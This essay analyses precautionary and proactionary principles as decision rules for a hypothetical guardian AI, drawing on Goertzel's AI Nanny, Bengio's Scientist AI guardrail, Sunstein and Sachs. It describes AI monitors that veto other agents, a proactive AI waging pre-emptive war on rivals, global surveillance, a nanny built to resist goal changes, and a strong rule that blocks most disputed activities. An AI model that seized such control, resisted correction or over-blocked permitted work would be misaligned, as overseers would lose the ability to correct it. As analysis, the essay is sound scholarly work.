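# Precautionary and proactionary principles as decision rules for a guardian AI

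## What a guardian AI is and why it needs a decision rule

A guardian AI is a hypothetical artificial intelligence that has the task of protecting humanity and the power to permit or block dangerous activities, such as experiments on new viruses or the construction of more capable machines. It would often have to judge activities that could do great good or great harm, so it would need a decision rule, meaning a fixed way to get from its estimates about an activity to a decision to permit or block it.

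Arguments about such rules are older than the idea of a guardian AI, and they mostly concern governments. Precautionary principles favour restraint when an activity may cause serious harm and the science is unsettled. The proactionary principle, proposed by the philosopher Max More, leaves innovation free by default and requires anyone who wants to restrict it to justify the restriction. More is a transhumanist, part of a movement that hopes to use technology to overcome the present limits of the human body and mind. A rule that works tolerably for a food-safety agency may have quite different effects in a machine with authority over all of humanity, so it helps to look at the machine first.

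### Goertzel's AI Nanny

The AI researcher Ben Goertzel (2011) did the most to shape the idea. His *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?* proposed a machine that would delay the "singularity" by keeping the planet under control while people worked out how to bring about a good one. In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) describes a process in which machines become more intelligent than humans and each generation of machines then creates a more intelligent one. Goertzel thought this was probably near and that nobody could tell whether it would bring bliss or destruction. He chose the word "nanny" because a nanny looks after children until they grow up and then leaves.

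Goertzel's argument has five premises. First, nobody can practicably halt the advance of technology. Second, as technology advances, small groups can do more damage with less money and less intelligence. Third, humans also become less able to monitor what everyone is doing. Fourth, building a nanny is much easier than building something with a predictably high chance of producing a good singularity. Fifth, a permanent or very long ban on new technology is undesirable. Goertzel marks the last premise as a value judgement and calls the others likely but not certain. Critics targeted the fourth premise. Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon replied that a safe nanny would require solving nearly all the safety problems of self-improving AI, as Turchin, Denkenberger and Green (2019) report in *Global Solutions vs. Local Solutions for the AI Safety Problem*.

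The machine would have general intelligence "somewhat above the human level", which Goertzel glosses, rather generously, as perhaps the distance between humans and apes. It would draw on worldwide surveillance, both online and in the physical world. It would control a huge number of robots and have connections to robot factories, self-driving cars and the automation systems of homes and buildings. It would choose whatever actions it calculated would best serve an explicit set of goals:

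- not to modify those goals, and not to raise its own intelligence quickly;
- to hand control of the world to a more intelligent AI within 200 years;
- to help abolish disease, involuntary death and the scarcity of useful goods;
- to prevent technologies that would threaten its ability to do the rest;
- to avoid actions whose results a strong majority of humans would oppose if they knew of them beforehand;
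- to stay open to thoughtful people who suggest that it is misreading its goals.

Goertzel calls the sketch simplified and the 200-year figure arbitrary. A year later, in *Should humanity build a global AI nanny to delay the singularity*, Goertzel (2012) left open whether the nanny would delay the singularity forever or only until humanity understood it better.

Suppose a laboratory asks this machine for permission to release a vaccine that spreads from person to person. The vaccine would probably end malaria, but it might also mutate and cause a pandemic, with a probability nobody can state. The goal of abolishing disease favours approval, while the goal of preventing threatening technologies favours refusal. If the public is split, the clause about a strong majority does not help either. Goertzel's list does not specify how likely a disaster must be before the machine steps in, how many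 cured patients would offset it, or who has to produce the evidence, so a decision rule would have to.

### Advice, veto and first action

How much a guardian AI's decision rule matters depends on what the AI can do with its conclusions. The weakest kind of guardian only gives advice. According to the reading-group notes *Superintelligence 15*, Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* uses "oracle" for an AI that only answers questions and "sovereign" for one that acts autonomously in the world. With an oracle, humans make the decision, so their rule matters most. The oracle's rule still has some influence because it can affect what people are shown. *Superintelligence 15* warns that any preview of the future must leave out a great deal, and that people will catch a mistake only if the AI directs their attention to it.

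A guardian with a veto can stop what others propose but can't start anything itself. Small versions of this exist as designs. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio et al., 2025) proposes a "Scientist AI" that would estimate the probability that another AI's proposed action leads to harm. It raises a warning, which can be used to block the action, if the estimate crosses a threshold or if harm is plausible under any reasonable reading of the safety goals. Plausibility can be a much lower bar than a probability threshold, so the design contains two different decision rules. In an example from *AI Safety* (2026), an AI agent proposes to deploy a software patch, and the surrounding system compares the forecast benefits, harms and uncertainty with preset thresholds before allowing it.

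*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) defines a guardrail mathematically, and the choice of threshold has consequences that are easy to miss. Odds are the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it does not, and log-odds are the logarithm of the odds. The guardrail withholds an answer if giving it, rather than abstaining, would raise the log-odds of a designated harm by α or more. A difference between logarithms corresponds to a ratio, so an α of 0.69, roughly the natural logarithm of 2, blocks any answer that doubles the odds of harm. It does so whether the odds rise from one millionth to two millionths or from one tenth to two tenths. A limit on the absolute increase would treat those two cases very differently.

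The scheme also assumes that abstaining is safe. Where abstaining carries a risk, the threshold needs a separate analysis, and the designers must supply a conservative fallback action. The assumption matters much more when the system blocks a vaccine during an epidemic than when it declines to answer a question.

Goertzel's nanny would go further and act first, since its cameras and robots could let it close a laboratory before anyone there had asked for permission. Turchin and colleagues, drawing on work by Daniel Dewey, separate a proactive AI, which would prevent rival AIs from coming into existence and might wage pre-emptive war to do so, from a reactive one, which would only limit the danger rivals pose. Acting first depends more on wide reach than on great intelligence. Turchin's *Narrow AI Nanny* describes an "AI police" without superintelligence that would watch the whole world, predict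 terrorists' actions and stop them in advance. The physicist Max Tegmark includes a similar but more comfortable arrangement among his scenarios for the future. As Conn (2017) summarizes it in *AI Aftermath Scenarios*, a "Benevolent Dictator" runs society and enforces strict rules, and most people think this is a good thing.

The power to veto differs less from the power to act first than it seems to. A worldwide veto isn't binding unless something detects and stops the people who ignore it, which again requires the surveillance and robots.

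### Risk, uncertainty and the burden of proof

The largest questions a guardian AI faces look more like uncertainty than risk. A gambler at a fair roulette wheel faces risk because she knows the probability of every outcome, while a walker who finds an unfamiliar mushroom faces uncertainty because he has no sound basis for estimating the probability that it is poisonous. In *Beneficial Precaution*, the legal scholar Edward Rubin asks what policy makers should do when some specialists predict a catastrophe and others dismiss the concern, and takes the singularity as his case.

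A machine can always produce a probability for the mushroom too, but the walker is no better informed unless the number has some basis. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge a technical form of this problem in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*. If their system gives a scenario a probability of effectively zero, its estimate of the harm from that scenario becomes undefined, because the calculation divides by that probability. Radically new technologies seem a likely place for this to happen.

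Expected value is the sum of the values of the possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. Suppose a traveller has a flight to catch. If she takes the early train, she will certainly lose an hour waiting at the airport. If she takes the late train, she loses no time when it runs on time, but one time in twenty it runs so late that she misses the flight and loses ten hours. Her expected loss on the late train is ten hours divided by twenty, or half an hour. This is less than the hour she would lose on the early train, so she takes the late train if she goes by expected value.

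Maximin picks the option whose worst possible outcome is least bad. At worst, the same traveller loses one hour by taking the early train and ten by taking the late one, so maximin puts her on the early train, even if the late train fails only once in ten thousand journeys. Maximin needs no probabilities, which makes it attractive under uncertainty, but it also ignores any probabilities the traveller does have. A guardian that followed it would give a one-in-a-trillion chance of extinction the same weight as a one-in-two chance.

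Some harms are irreversible, like burning the only copies of the family photographs. Human extinction is the extreme case, because nobody would remain to repair anything. Bans can also cause irreversible harm, such as the death of a patient whom a prohibited cure would have saved.

The burden of proof determines who must produce the evidence and what happens if nobody does. Suppose a tenant wants to keep a dog. In one building, the landlord must agree unless the neighbours show that the dog will be a nuisance. In the building next door, the tenant must show that it won't be. If nobody produces any evidence, the tenant can keep the dog in the first building but not in the second, even though the facts are the same.

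Much writing about AI puts the burden of proof on the builders. In *Plan B for Strong AI*, the historian Michael Bess (2020) argues that humankind should not build machines this powerful unless someone can show that they are reliably stable and obedient. David Kyler (2026), who directs a conservation group in the US state of Georgia, likewise puts the burden on AI's proponents in *Humanity must adopt safeguards on AI before it gets out of control*. Under uncertainty, both sides lack evidence, so the choice of who bears the burden can largely decide the outcome.

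### A regulator without neighbours

National regulators get these choices wrong fairly often, and the damage stays limited partly because there are many regulators. Suppose one country bans a gene-edited crop and its neighbour plants it. After ten years, people in both countries can compare harvests and hospital records to see what harms the ban prevented and what benefits it gave up. A guardian AI that decided for the whole world would remove this comparison. People could still see the damage from a dangerous activity it permitted, if anyone survived, but they might never discover that a ban was wrong, because the benefits of the banned activity would never appear.

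Goertzel also argues for an AI nanny on the grounds that national restraint protects nobody when the danger crosses borders. If the United States stopped developing AI, synthetic biology and nanotechnology, he remarks, China and Russia would most likely see an opportunity rather than an example to follow. But an over-strict national rule deprives the world of less than it seems to, because the work moves abroad, while an over-strict guardian deprives the world of the whole benefit. Goertzel accepts that a nanny would need something like a world government, which could come from one party seizing the initiative or from closer cooperation among the great powers than exists today.

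A single decision-maker with one threshold makes the same mistake every time the same sort of case comes up, whereas a hundred agencies with slightly different thresholds will make different mistakes, some of which offset one another. Suppose a guardian AI permits any activity whose chance of causing a global catastrophe is no more than one in a thousand. If it approves 700 independent activities that each carry exactly that risk, the chance that none of them causes a catastrophe is about one half.

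Nor could people easily change the rule later, because Goertzel's design includes a strong inhibition against altering its goals. He takes up the case in which somebody notices a fatal flaw shortly after the machine starts running and nobody can undo the mistake. His whole reply is "Oops." He does give the system its goal of listening to people who think it has misread its instructions, but he admits that it might misread that goal as well. The fixed term raises a milder version of the same trouble. If researchers learned how to build a safe superintelligence after 20 years, everyone would still have to wait out the other 180, and Goertzel's answer to this is patience. So a rule that somebody picks in a hurry could stand for two centuries. (Whether anyone should build such a machine on these terms is a separate question, and the principles bear on that too.)

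### Rules that nobody wrote down

A designer might try to avoid choosing a principle by giving the AI a goal instead. One such goal is a survival-weighted objective, which counts human survival for more than other goods such as wealth, freedom or knowledge. An AI with this objective compares the futures its options may lead to, and it penalizes a future without humans so heavily that even a small chance of one can outweigh large gains elsewhere.

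A guardian AI has to give some weight to goods other than human survival. Turchin and colleagues rank the possible outcomes of advanced AI by human well-being. In the lowest-ranked outcome, "last man", at least one person survives, possibly in a "zoo". They consider this outcome unacceptable, though it would satisfy an objective based only on human survival.

Caring about survival does not tell anyone which rule to follow. Two 2026 essays in the online magazine Persuasion both appeal to survival but reach opposite conclusions. In *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence*, Andrea Miotti argues for a worldwide ban because superintelligence could drive humanity extinct. The reply, *The Misguided Panic About Superintelligence*, argues that AI might deliver vaccines against engineered viruses or help against an asteroid, so hampering it could take away tools people need to protect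 humanity. They disagree about how likely the various disasters are, and about which way to lean while that remains in dispute.

A machine with a survival-weighted objective would have to lean toward blocking or permitting in every case. Anyone who recorded its decisions could, after enough cases, describe the pattern. Perhaps it blocks any action that might kill everyone until somebody shows that the action is safe, or perhaps it permits any action with a high enough expected gain. Its objective would therefore work like a principle even if its designer had never considered the precautionary principle or Max More's proactionary principle, and the resulting principle might not be one that anybody would have chosen.

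## Weak and strong versions of the precautionary principle

The philosopher Per Sandin identified 19 formulations of the precautionary principle in 1999, according to Ahteensuu's *In Dubio Pro Natura* (2008). Nearly all of them allow or require action against a danger before there is scientific proof that the danger exists. They differ over how grave the danger must be, how strong the evidence must be and what action should follow, so a guardian AI could block an activity under one formulation that it would permit under another.

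### From German clean-air law to the European Commission

The precautionary principle entered West German law in the 1970s as the *Vorsorgeprinzip*, which Ahteensuu translates literally as foresight-planning. It appeared first in rules on air and water pollution and soon became a basic principle of German environmental law. In 1984 the federal interior ministry said that authorities should prevent damage to nature and act before the science was conclusive. It also called for research to detect dangers early and for cleaner processes in every sector of the economy. The famous later texts mostly omit these last two demands, as would a guardian AI that only grants or refuses permission.

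The World Charter for Nature, which the United Nations General Assembly adopted in 1982, is stricter. Anyone who proposes an activity likely to pose a significant risk to nature must demonstrate that the expected benefits outweigh the potential damage. If the possible adverse effects are not fully understood, the activity "should not proceed".

The countries around the North Sea adopted the principle more hesitantly. In a 1987 declaration, they accepted that they might have to control the most dangerous substances before "absolutely clear scientific evidence" had established a causal link. At their next conference, in 1990, they went further and promised to act "even when there is no scientific evidence" of such a link, at least for toxic substances that persist and build up in living things.

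The most quoted version is Principle 15 of the Rio Declaration, adopted at the 1992 United Nations Conference on Environment and Development. Under it, states that face a threat of "serious or irreversible damage" may not cite a "lack of full scientific certainty" as grounds for delaying cost-effective protection. States need apply this approach only according to their capabilities.

In 1998 the Science and Environmental Health Network, an American environmental organisation, gathered about 35 scientists, lawyers, policy makers and environmentalists at Wingspread, a conference centre in Wisconsin. They stated that "precautionary measures should be taken" when an activity "raises threats of harm to human health or the environment", even if science has not fully established some of the causes and effects. Whoever proposes the activity, "rather than the public, should bear the burden of proof".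 The fuller text in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* also requires an open and democratic process and an examination of all the alternatives, including doing nothing, but does not mention cost.

The European Commission tried to standardize the principle in a communication of February 2000. Under this text, the principle applies where the evidence is insufficient, inconclusive or uncertain, but a preliminary scientific evaluation gives reasonable grounds for concern that an effect could be more dangerous than the European Union's chosen level of protection allows. The Commission treats precaution as a tool of risk management, so scientists first identify the risk and officials then decide how to handle the remaining uncertainty. Ahteensuu notes that national precautionary policies within the EU continued to vary widely.

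### Harm, evidence and response

*The Lack of Clarity in the Precautionary Principle* (Turner and Hartzell, 2004) summarizes the philosopher Neil Manson's analysis, in which every version of the principle contains a damage condition, a knowledge condition and a remedy. Each version therefore has the form "if an activity threatens harm of kind H, and the evidence for the threat reaches level E, then response R follows." Sandin identifies much the same parts, and he also separates formulations that make the response obligatory from those that only make it justified.

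| Text | Harm | Evidence | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| World Charter for Nature (1982) | Significant risk to nature | Nobody fully understands the possible effects | The activity should not proceed |
| North Sea declaration (1987) | Possibly damaging effects of the most dangerous substances | No absolutely clear proof of a causal link yet | Controls may be necessary |
| Rio Declaration (1992) | Serious or irreversible damage | Full scientific certainty is lacking | Nobody may cite the uncertainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures |
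| Wingspread statement (1998) | Any harm to human health or the environment | Science has not fully established some causes and effects | Precautionary measures, with the burden of proof on the proponent |
| European Commission communication (2000) | Effects too dangerous for the chosen level of protection | Inconclusive, but with reasonable grounds for concern | Authorities have a reason to take measures |

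The harm slot helps determine which activities the principle covers before anybody looks at evidence. Turner and Hartzell ask about a person who uses a little weed killer in a kitchen garden. The Rio principle doesn't apply, because this falls well short of serious or irreversible damage, but the Wingspread wording seems to. The slot also has to specify who or what may suffer the harm. Genetically modified crops might feed hungry people and damage the land around them, in which case concern for health and concern for the environment would conflict. For a guardian charged with protecting humanity, the slot would presumably specify people, but its designers would still have to choose a level of protection, as the European Union had to.

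Turner and Hartzell see a dilemma in how much evidence of harm the principle should require. If the slightest indication is enough, the principle applies to every risky activity. If the standard is high, the principle does not apply when the science is uncertain, which is the situation it was meant for. The philosopher David Resnik looks for a middle course by requiring that a threat be plausible, which he distinguishes from probable. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, his test requires a scientific argument for the threat, such as an analogy or a precedent. Resnik accepts that a threat can pass this test even when people think it almost impossible. The plausibility trigger in the Scientist AI design sets a similarly low bar.

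Any threshold of evidence for precaution will lead to two kinds of error, which Ahteensuu describes in statistical terms. A type-I error is a false alarm, in which a regulator wrongly concludes that a technology is unsafe. A type-II error is a missed danger. For a given body of evidence, a regulator who wants fewer missed dangers has to accept more false alarms. Scientists usually prefer to minimize false alarms, to avoid publishing effects that don't exist. A regulator has no obvious reason to share that preference, and a guardian AI that inherited it from the scientific literature would be biased against precaution without anyone noticing.

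The part of the principle that specifies the response is often the vaguest. Turner and Hartzell distinguish between abstaining from an activity, making the harm less likely, reducing its size and preparing in advance to repair it. Manson's list of remedies includes postponing the activity, encouraging research on alternatives and trying to reduce the uncertainty. So a requirement that "precautionary measures should be taken" might mean a ban or a warning label. Turner and Hartzell considered requiring the most effective measures, but it is difficult to know which measures work when the causes are in dispute.

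### Where the line falls

A machine can follow the weak or strong version of the precautionary principle only if that version is defined exactly. Under the weak version, lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective protection against serious harm. Under the strong version, authorities must restrict an activity that may cause harm until its proponents show that it is safe.

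The weak principle is close to a paraphrase of Rio. The strong principle goes further than the Wingspread statement it resembles, which puts the burden of proof on the proponent but does not specify what happens when the proponent offers no proof. The World Charter for Nature does cover that case, stating that an activity whose effects are poorly understood should not proceed, but it applies only to significant risks. No single text in the table quite matches the strong principle, which critics and defenders have put together from several.

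Writers draw the line between weak and strong versions in different places. Sunstein (2008), in *Precautions & nature*, describes a continuum from versions "to which no reasonable person could object", such as Rio, to versions that would force governments to rethink their regulation of risk altogether. He also argues that the strongest versions are incoherent because the measures they require create risks of their own. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls Rio weaker because it only rules out uncertainty as an excuse for inaction, whereas the Wingspread wording puts more weight on taking measures.

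Bermejo-Luque and Rodríguez-Alcázar (2023), in *Justifying the Precautionary Principle as a political principle*, sort the versions into three groups. Under strong versions, the mere possibility of severe damage is enough to justify measures, normally prohibitions, whatever they cost and however unlikely the damage. Under moderate versions, which they find in texts of the European Commission and UNESCO, the possibility of severe and irreversible damage gives authorities a reason to act. Under weak versions, uncertainty neither rules out measures nor justifies them. Their example of a weak version is a ministerial declaration that European governments adopted at Bergen in 1990. The example is awkward because whether the declaration is weak depends on which sentence one reads. One sentence is much like Rio's, but the sentence before it obliges governments to anticipate and prevent the causes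 of environmental degradation.

Others go by the burden of proof, and call a version strong if the proponent has to prove safety and weak if the objector has to prove danger. A version can also be called weak if it covers only serious or irreversible damage. These two criteria can classify the same rule in opposite ways. Suppose one law requires soap makers to print a warning if an ingredient could conceivably irritate the skin, and another forbids a new type of nuclear reactor until its builder has shown that it cannot melt down. The reactor law is the strong one by burden of proof, but the soap law is the strong one by harm, because it applies to trivial harm, even though the warning costs manufacturers very little.

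Bermejo-Luque and Rodríguez-Alcázar conclude that strength has several dimensions, including the burden of proof, the type of evidence, the gravity of the harm and the force of the measures. Ahteensuu is more critical, finding the usual distinction ambiguous and misleading, partly because some "strong" versions are not especially strong. He would rather judge each formulation separately in its intended setting. That seems right for drafting laws, but the two labels remain useful for a guardian AI if they keep the fixed meanings given above, because those meanings separate a rule about what counts as a reason from a rule about what happens by default.

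European regulation of genetically modified crops shows how much the default can matter. Under a 2001 directive, applicants had to demonstrate that a modified organism was safe before releasing it, and regulators did not have to demonstrate a risk. Governments also invoked the precautionary principle to justify an informal moratorium, and Ahteensuu records that the EU authorized no such crops between late 1999 and 2004. Meanwhile, as Turner and Hartzell observed in 2004, American grocery stores sold many products made from modified organisms. The moratorium was political as well as legal, so it isn't a clean test of the strong principle.

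### Whether the weak version is trivial

The Rio wording may be too weak to serve as a rule, though no reasonable person could object to it. Turner and Hartzell, following the philosopher Carl Cranor, point out that it implies nothing about what anyone is morally required to do. A factory owner can release an untested chemical for profit and still comply, as long as he doesn't use scientific uncertainty to justify taking no precautions.

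In the three-slot sentence, a complete precautionary principle goes from facts about harm and evidence to a response. Under the Rio principle, those facts lead only to a restriction on argument. The principle rules out reasoning from "no one has proved the danger" to "we can wait", but it allows other reasons for waiting, such as that protection costs too much or that another danger is more urgent. Sandin concedes that the Rio formulation does not fit his if-then scheme. The charge is therefore correct as far as it goes, since Principle 15 alone does not produce a decision.

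The best reply is that people have used the argument that the Rio sentence forbids. In February 1991, during negotiations for the United Nations Framework Convention on Climate Change, Vanuatu's ambassador, Robert van Lierop, said that small island states had no time to wait for conclusive proof, "as some have suggested in the past". He added, "The proof, we fear, will kill us." *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (Druzin, Boute and Ramsden, 2025) quotes the speech as a parallel to present arguments over AI. Turner and Hartzell have no doubt that the drafters of the Rio sentence were answering people who wanted to postpone limits on greenhouse gases until all the evidence was in. Van Lierop was an interested party and named no one, so his speech is evidence that negotiators had met the argument, but it does not establish how much delay the argument caused.

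Asbestos better illustrates the harm that waiting can do. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, regulators often disregarded possible harms because nobody had proved the causal connection, such as the one between asbestos and lung disease. By the time scientists had established it, it was often too late to prevent severe damage. A rule that only barred regulators from using lack of proof as an excuse for inaction could have saved lives, provided they had no other excuse.

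If officials accept uncertainty as a reason to wait, anyone who profits from waiting has a motive to manufacture it. Bermejo-Luque and Rodríguez-Alcázar report that manufactured uncertainty has hampered action against threats to health and the environment. Oddly, they list this among the abuses that the precautionary principle made possible, though the weak version should discourage it because doubt no longer excuses delay. However, Ahteensuu notes that interested parties can always dispute whether the evidence has reached the required level, so they can question whether the threat is credible instead of arguing that it is uncertain.

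Something like this happened in the 2024 debate over a Californian AI safety bill. Druzin and colleagues quote the Chamber of Progress, a technology industry group, which dismissed the bill's concerns as "speculative fiction about imagined threats" with no basis in reality. The weak principle doesn't help against this objection, because it applies only where there is a threat, and the group denied that there was one. Rio excludes the objection that a threat is uncertain but still allows the objection that it is imaginary, which may in some cases be true.

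A different reply starts from the duties that people already have. If a lifeguard has a duty to rescue swimmers, a rule that disqualifies one excuse for staying in the chair matters, because without an excuse the duty stands. International courts have read precaution in roughly this way. Druzin and colleagues describe a 2011 advisory opinion from the seabed chamber of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea about states that sponsor contractors on the deep seabed. The chamber held that these states must take all appropriate measures to prevent damage if there are plausible indications of potential risks, even where evidence about the activity is insufficient. The duty came from the general obligation of due diligence, and precaution extended it to uncertain cases. In 2024 the tribunal took a similar view of greenhouse gases that pollute the sea, and held that states' duty to act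 does not depend on scientific certainty.

Druzin and colleagues want to extend this reasoning to the risk that AI could cause human extinction. They argue that states have a positive obligation to regulate, based partly on the right to life. They admit that the exact obligations remain unclear, and some lawyers deny that the principle applies beyond environmental matters in general international law. Still, the legal argument partly answers the charge that the weak version is trivial, because that version can change what someone with a duty to protect must do, even though it doesn't determine an action by itself.

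### The two versions in the hands of a guardian

A guardian AI has such a duty by definition, so the weak version is more useful to it than to the factory owner. The contagious malaria vaccine, for example, has an unknown chance of causing a pandemic. Under the weak principle, the guardian may not use the lack of proof of danger as a reason to approve the vaccine. It may still approve it because malaria kills people now, or because the other ways of controlling malaria are worse.

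The weak principle also does not require the guardian to refuse. It protects only cost-effective measures from postponement, and in the usual economic sense a cost-effective measure is the cheapest way to reach a given goal, so someone must already have decided how much protection is wanted. The guardian would have to weigh the deaths that a refusal would fail to prevent against a pandemic whose probability it doesn't know, and Principle 15 gives no method for doing so. One guardian could approve nearly everything and another refuse nearly everything, and both would comply as long as neither used a lack of full scientific certainty as its reason for an approval. An auditor would therefore have to inspect the guardian's reasoning, because a breach could not be found from a list of its decisions.

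The strong principle produces a decision much more readily. The vaccine may cause harm and its makers have not shown that it is safe, so the guardian refuses it. The difference would be large in practice because it affects every case with inconclusive evidence. In a hypothetical set of 100 proposals, 15 have been proved safe, 5 have been proved dangerous and 80 remain in dispute. Under the strong principle, the guardian permits 15. If objectors had to prove danger instead, it would permit 95. The weak principle alone does not determine whether the guardian should permit the 80 disputed proposals.

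Much then depends on what "safe" means. If the makers must exclude every possible harm, they will fail, because no experiment can do that. If they must only show that the remaining risk is acceptable, the designers have to say what is acceptable, and the strong principle depends on a threshold, much as other rules do. Druzin and colleagues' tribunal cases and the Commission's communication both require plausible indications or reasonable grounds for concern, not just the possibility of harm. Without such a requirement, a guardian could refuse something as ordinary as a new bread recipe.

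A veto is also poorly suited to most of the measures in the response slot. A regulator can require labels, monitoring or further research, while a guardian that can only answer yes or no has to treat small and large worries alike. It could do better if it could attach conditions to its approval. The European directive on genetically modified organisms provides for something similar, with containment reduced and the scale of release increased step by step, only if evaluation of the earlier steps indicates that the next one can go ahead. This is sensible for a crop but harder for a vaccine that spreads by itself, because after the first release nobody controls how large the next step will be.

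Under the strong principle, the vaccine's makers may be unable to show that it is safe. They can test for mutations in the laboratory and perhaps among volunteers on a remote island, but some mutations might appear only after the vaccine had passed through millions of people. The guardian would then have to allow the release to get the evidence it requires. A refusal that everyone intended as temporary would last until somebody found another kind of evidence or lowered the standard of proof.

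## Whether the strong version contradicts itself

A guardian that follows the strong principle refuses the contagious malaria vaccine because its makers cannot show that it is safe. But people will go on dying of malaria, and nobody has shown that refusing is safe either. Cases like this led the American legal scholar Cass Sunstein to argue, in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (2003), that the strong principle gives no guidance, because if it is applied to every option, it forbids them all, including doing nothing.

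### The paralysis argument

Sunstein first fixes the version he is attacking. Under it, authorities must regulate whenever there is a possible risk to health, safety or the environment, even if the evidence is speculative and regulation is expensive. A possible risk has to be scientifically plausible, but only minimally so. The argument then has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Every option carries a possible risk of harm, whether the authorities ban an activity, restrict it or leave it alone.
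2. The strong principle forbids any option that carries a possible risk of harm.
3. Therefore, the strong principle forbids every option.

In support of the first premise, Sunstein gives examples of regulation that itself does harm. Long testing protects patients from dangerous drugs, but it also keeps good drugs from patients who need them now. When the US Environmental Protection Agency tried to ban asbestos, many of the likely substitutes were carcinogens too. Regulation also costs money, and since richer people tend to be healthier, some researchers have estimated how much regulatory spending causes one additional death, with estimates including $7.25 million and $15 million. Sunstein endorses no figure and accepts that the connection itself is disputed. Disputed evidence is enough for his argument, because the strong principle applies even when the evidence of harm is speculative.

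In a dispute over arsenic in American drinking water, the strong principle forbids both the existing limit and the proposed one, because each carries a possible risk of death. In the worst case, the existing limit of 50 parts per billion might have caused more than 100 deaths a year. The proposed limit of 10 parts per billion would have cost over $200 million a year and might have saved as few as five lives. On the most pessimistic estimate, spending that much could itself cause perhaps 30 deaths. Someone who compared these figures could at least reach a decision, but the principle as Sunstein reads it contains no instruction to compare them.

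The second premise, that the principle covers precautions and inaction, is easier to dispute. The Wingspread statement covers activities, and a ban on an activity is not obviously an activity. Sunstein includes bans because a regulation that causes preventable deaths is "hardly precautionary". Anyone who rejects his conclusion must deny that every option is risky enough to matter, that the principle covers precautions and inaction, or that it forbids things outright.

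### Why the rule seems to give answers

Sunstein argues that many people find the strong principle useful, even if it forbids everything, because they look at some of the risks and miss the others. People dislike losses more than they like equal gains, so they give more weight to the harm a new drug might do than to the cures they would forgo. Many also assume that nature is benign and that danger comes mainly from human interference. They notice dangers that come easily to mind, such as air crashes, and overlook others, such as heat waves. They focus on how bad an outcome would be and neglect its probability. During the sniper attacks around Washington in October 2002, for example, some people took precautions that involved extra driving and so probably increased their own danger (Sunstein 2002, *The Paralyzing Principle*). People who concentrate on one problem also tend to overlook a regulation's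 effects elsewhere.

Ordinary prudence also makes the principle attractive. Most people would rather lose $20 for certain than face a one per cent chance of losing $1,980, although the gamble's expected loss is slightly smaller, at $19.80. People buy insurance for much the same reason. But the comparison works only if the precaution is a small, certain loss, which it is not if it may itself kill people.

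Sunstein finds some support for his psychological account in the uneven record of governments. Europe has been stricter than the United States about hormones in beef, while the United States has been stricter about mad cow disease in beef and blood donations. No country is cautious about everything, and he argues that none could be. But the record doesn't show that psychology explains the pattern, since interest groups could produce it too. Sunstein mentions European farmers who invoke precaution to keep out American competitors. The paralysis argument doesn't depend on his psychological account.

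A guardian AI need not share these human habits, but its designers could build in the same blind spot. If the guardian receives a file on each proposed activity and searches it for dangers, it will find the dangers of approving the activity but may miss the dangers of refusing it, because nobody submits a file on those.

### Life extension and the first experiment

The bioethicists John Harris and Søren Holm came to a similar conclusion in 2002 while answering an argument against technologies that would lengthen human life. Holding back such a technology to avoid possible harm also does harm, because people die of diseases that the research might have prevented. A principle that requires people to prevent harm would then require them not to apply that principle, which Harris and Holm call the paradox of precaution.

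They also object that the principle would prevent people from learning. Uncertainty about genetically modified plants was greatest before anyone had made one, when theoretical models predicted harm and nobody had data to test them. Applying the principle then would have stopped the work that produced the data. The vaccine makers who can't prove safety without a release face the same problem at a later stage.

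The philosopher Steve Clarke applied the argument to the catastrophes that people fear from artificial intelligence, nanotechnology and genetic engineering. He argued that versions of the principle strong enough to support heavy restrictions on this research lead to contradictory recommendations. This could happen with AI, because unrestricted development might cause one catastrophe, but a ban might leave people without a defence against another, such as an engineered virus.

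Harris and Holm's objections only work against a very strong rule, one that requires measures that effectively prevent the possibility of harm, such as a moratorium or a prohibition, even if the causal link is weak and the harm unlikely. This rule is stronger than the Rio and Wingspread texts, though Harris and Holm present it as a fairly weak reading of them. Rio applies only to cost-effective measures, and Wingspread does not specify a ban. A more moderate rule could allow testing in stages, as the European directive on modified organisms does, beginning with a few plants in a greenhouse. It could also vary the evidence needed for a precaution according to the stakes. A faint suspicion might justify a cheap measure against a global disaster but not a ban on a promising cancer drug.

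This reply answers the worry about the first experiment fairly well. It answers the paradox only by giving up the strong form, and Sunstein would hardly disagree, since he calls the weak versions "unobjectionable". Ahteensuu (2007), in *Defending the Precautionary Principle Against Three Criticisms*, likewise concludes that the charges of vagueness, incoherence and adverse effects do not justify abandoning the principle as a whole, which leaves room for abandoning its strongest versions. A guardian that demanded more or less evidence depending on what would be lost by refusing would already be weighing harms and benefits, and its designers would have to specify how it should weigh them.

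### Keeping the default

The simplest way to save the strong principle is to apply it only to new activities. The vaccine makers must then prove that the vaccine is safe, but nobody has to prove that refusing it is safe, so the principle always gives an answer. This removes the contradiction, but it ignores the people who die of malaria after a refusal. A private citizen may reasonably feel less responsible for deaths she fails to prevent than for deaths she causes. That reasoning is much weaker for a guardian, whose job is to prevent deaths.

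The legal scholar Noah Sachs offers a more practical defence in *Rescuing the Strong Precautionary Principle from Its Critics* (2011). In his version, regulation applies by presumption when an activity poses serious threats, even if scientists don't fully understand them, but the activity's proponent can overcome the presumption. The US Food and Drug Administration reviews new medicines in roughly this way, and Sachs finds the same structure in many licensing and permit programmes. Overcoming the presumption could even involve a cost-benefit test, in which a company has to prove that the benefits of its product outweigh the harms.

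Sachs also values the rule because it makes companies produce information. When he wrote, the US Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 required the Environmental Protection Agency to prove that a chemical posed an "unreasonable risk" before restricting it, and basic toxicity data were missing for the vast majority of chemicals in everyday products. A manufacturer that needs a licence has a reason to run the tests, and so would a laboratory that needed a guardian's approval.

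Sachs and Sunstein both cite drug licensing, but for opposite purposes. Sachs treats it as evidence that strong precaution works without paralysis, while Sunstein cites the delay it causes as evidence that strict licensing may not be precautionary at all. Both can be right, because the agency reaches decisions by applying the test to the companies' drugs and not to its own delays. Sachs explicitly denies only that the principle forbids things outright, but the licensing systems he relies on also exempt the regulator from the test.

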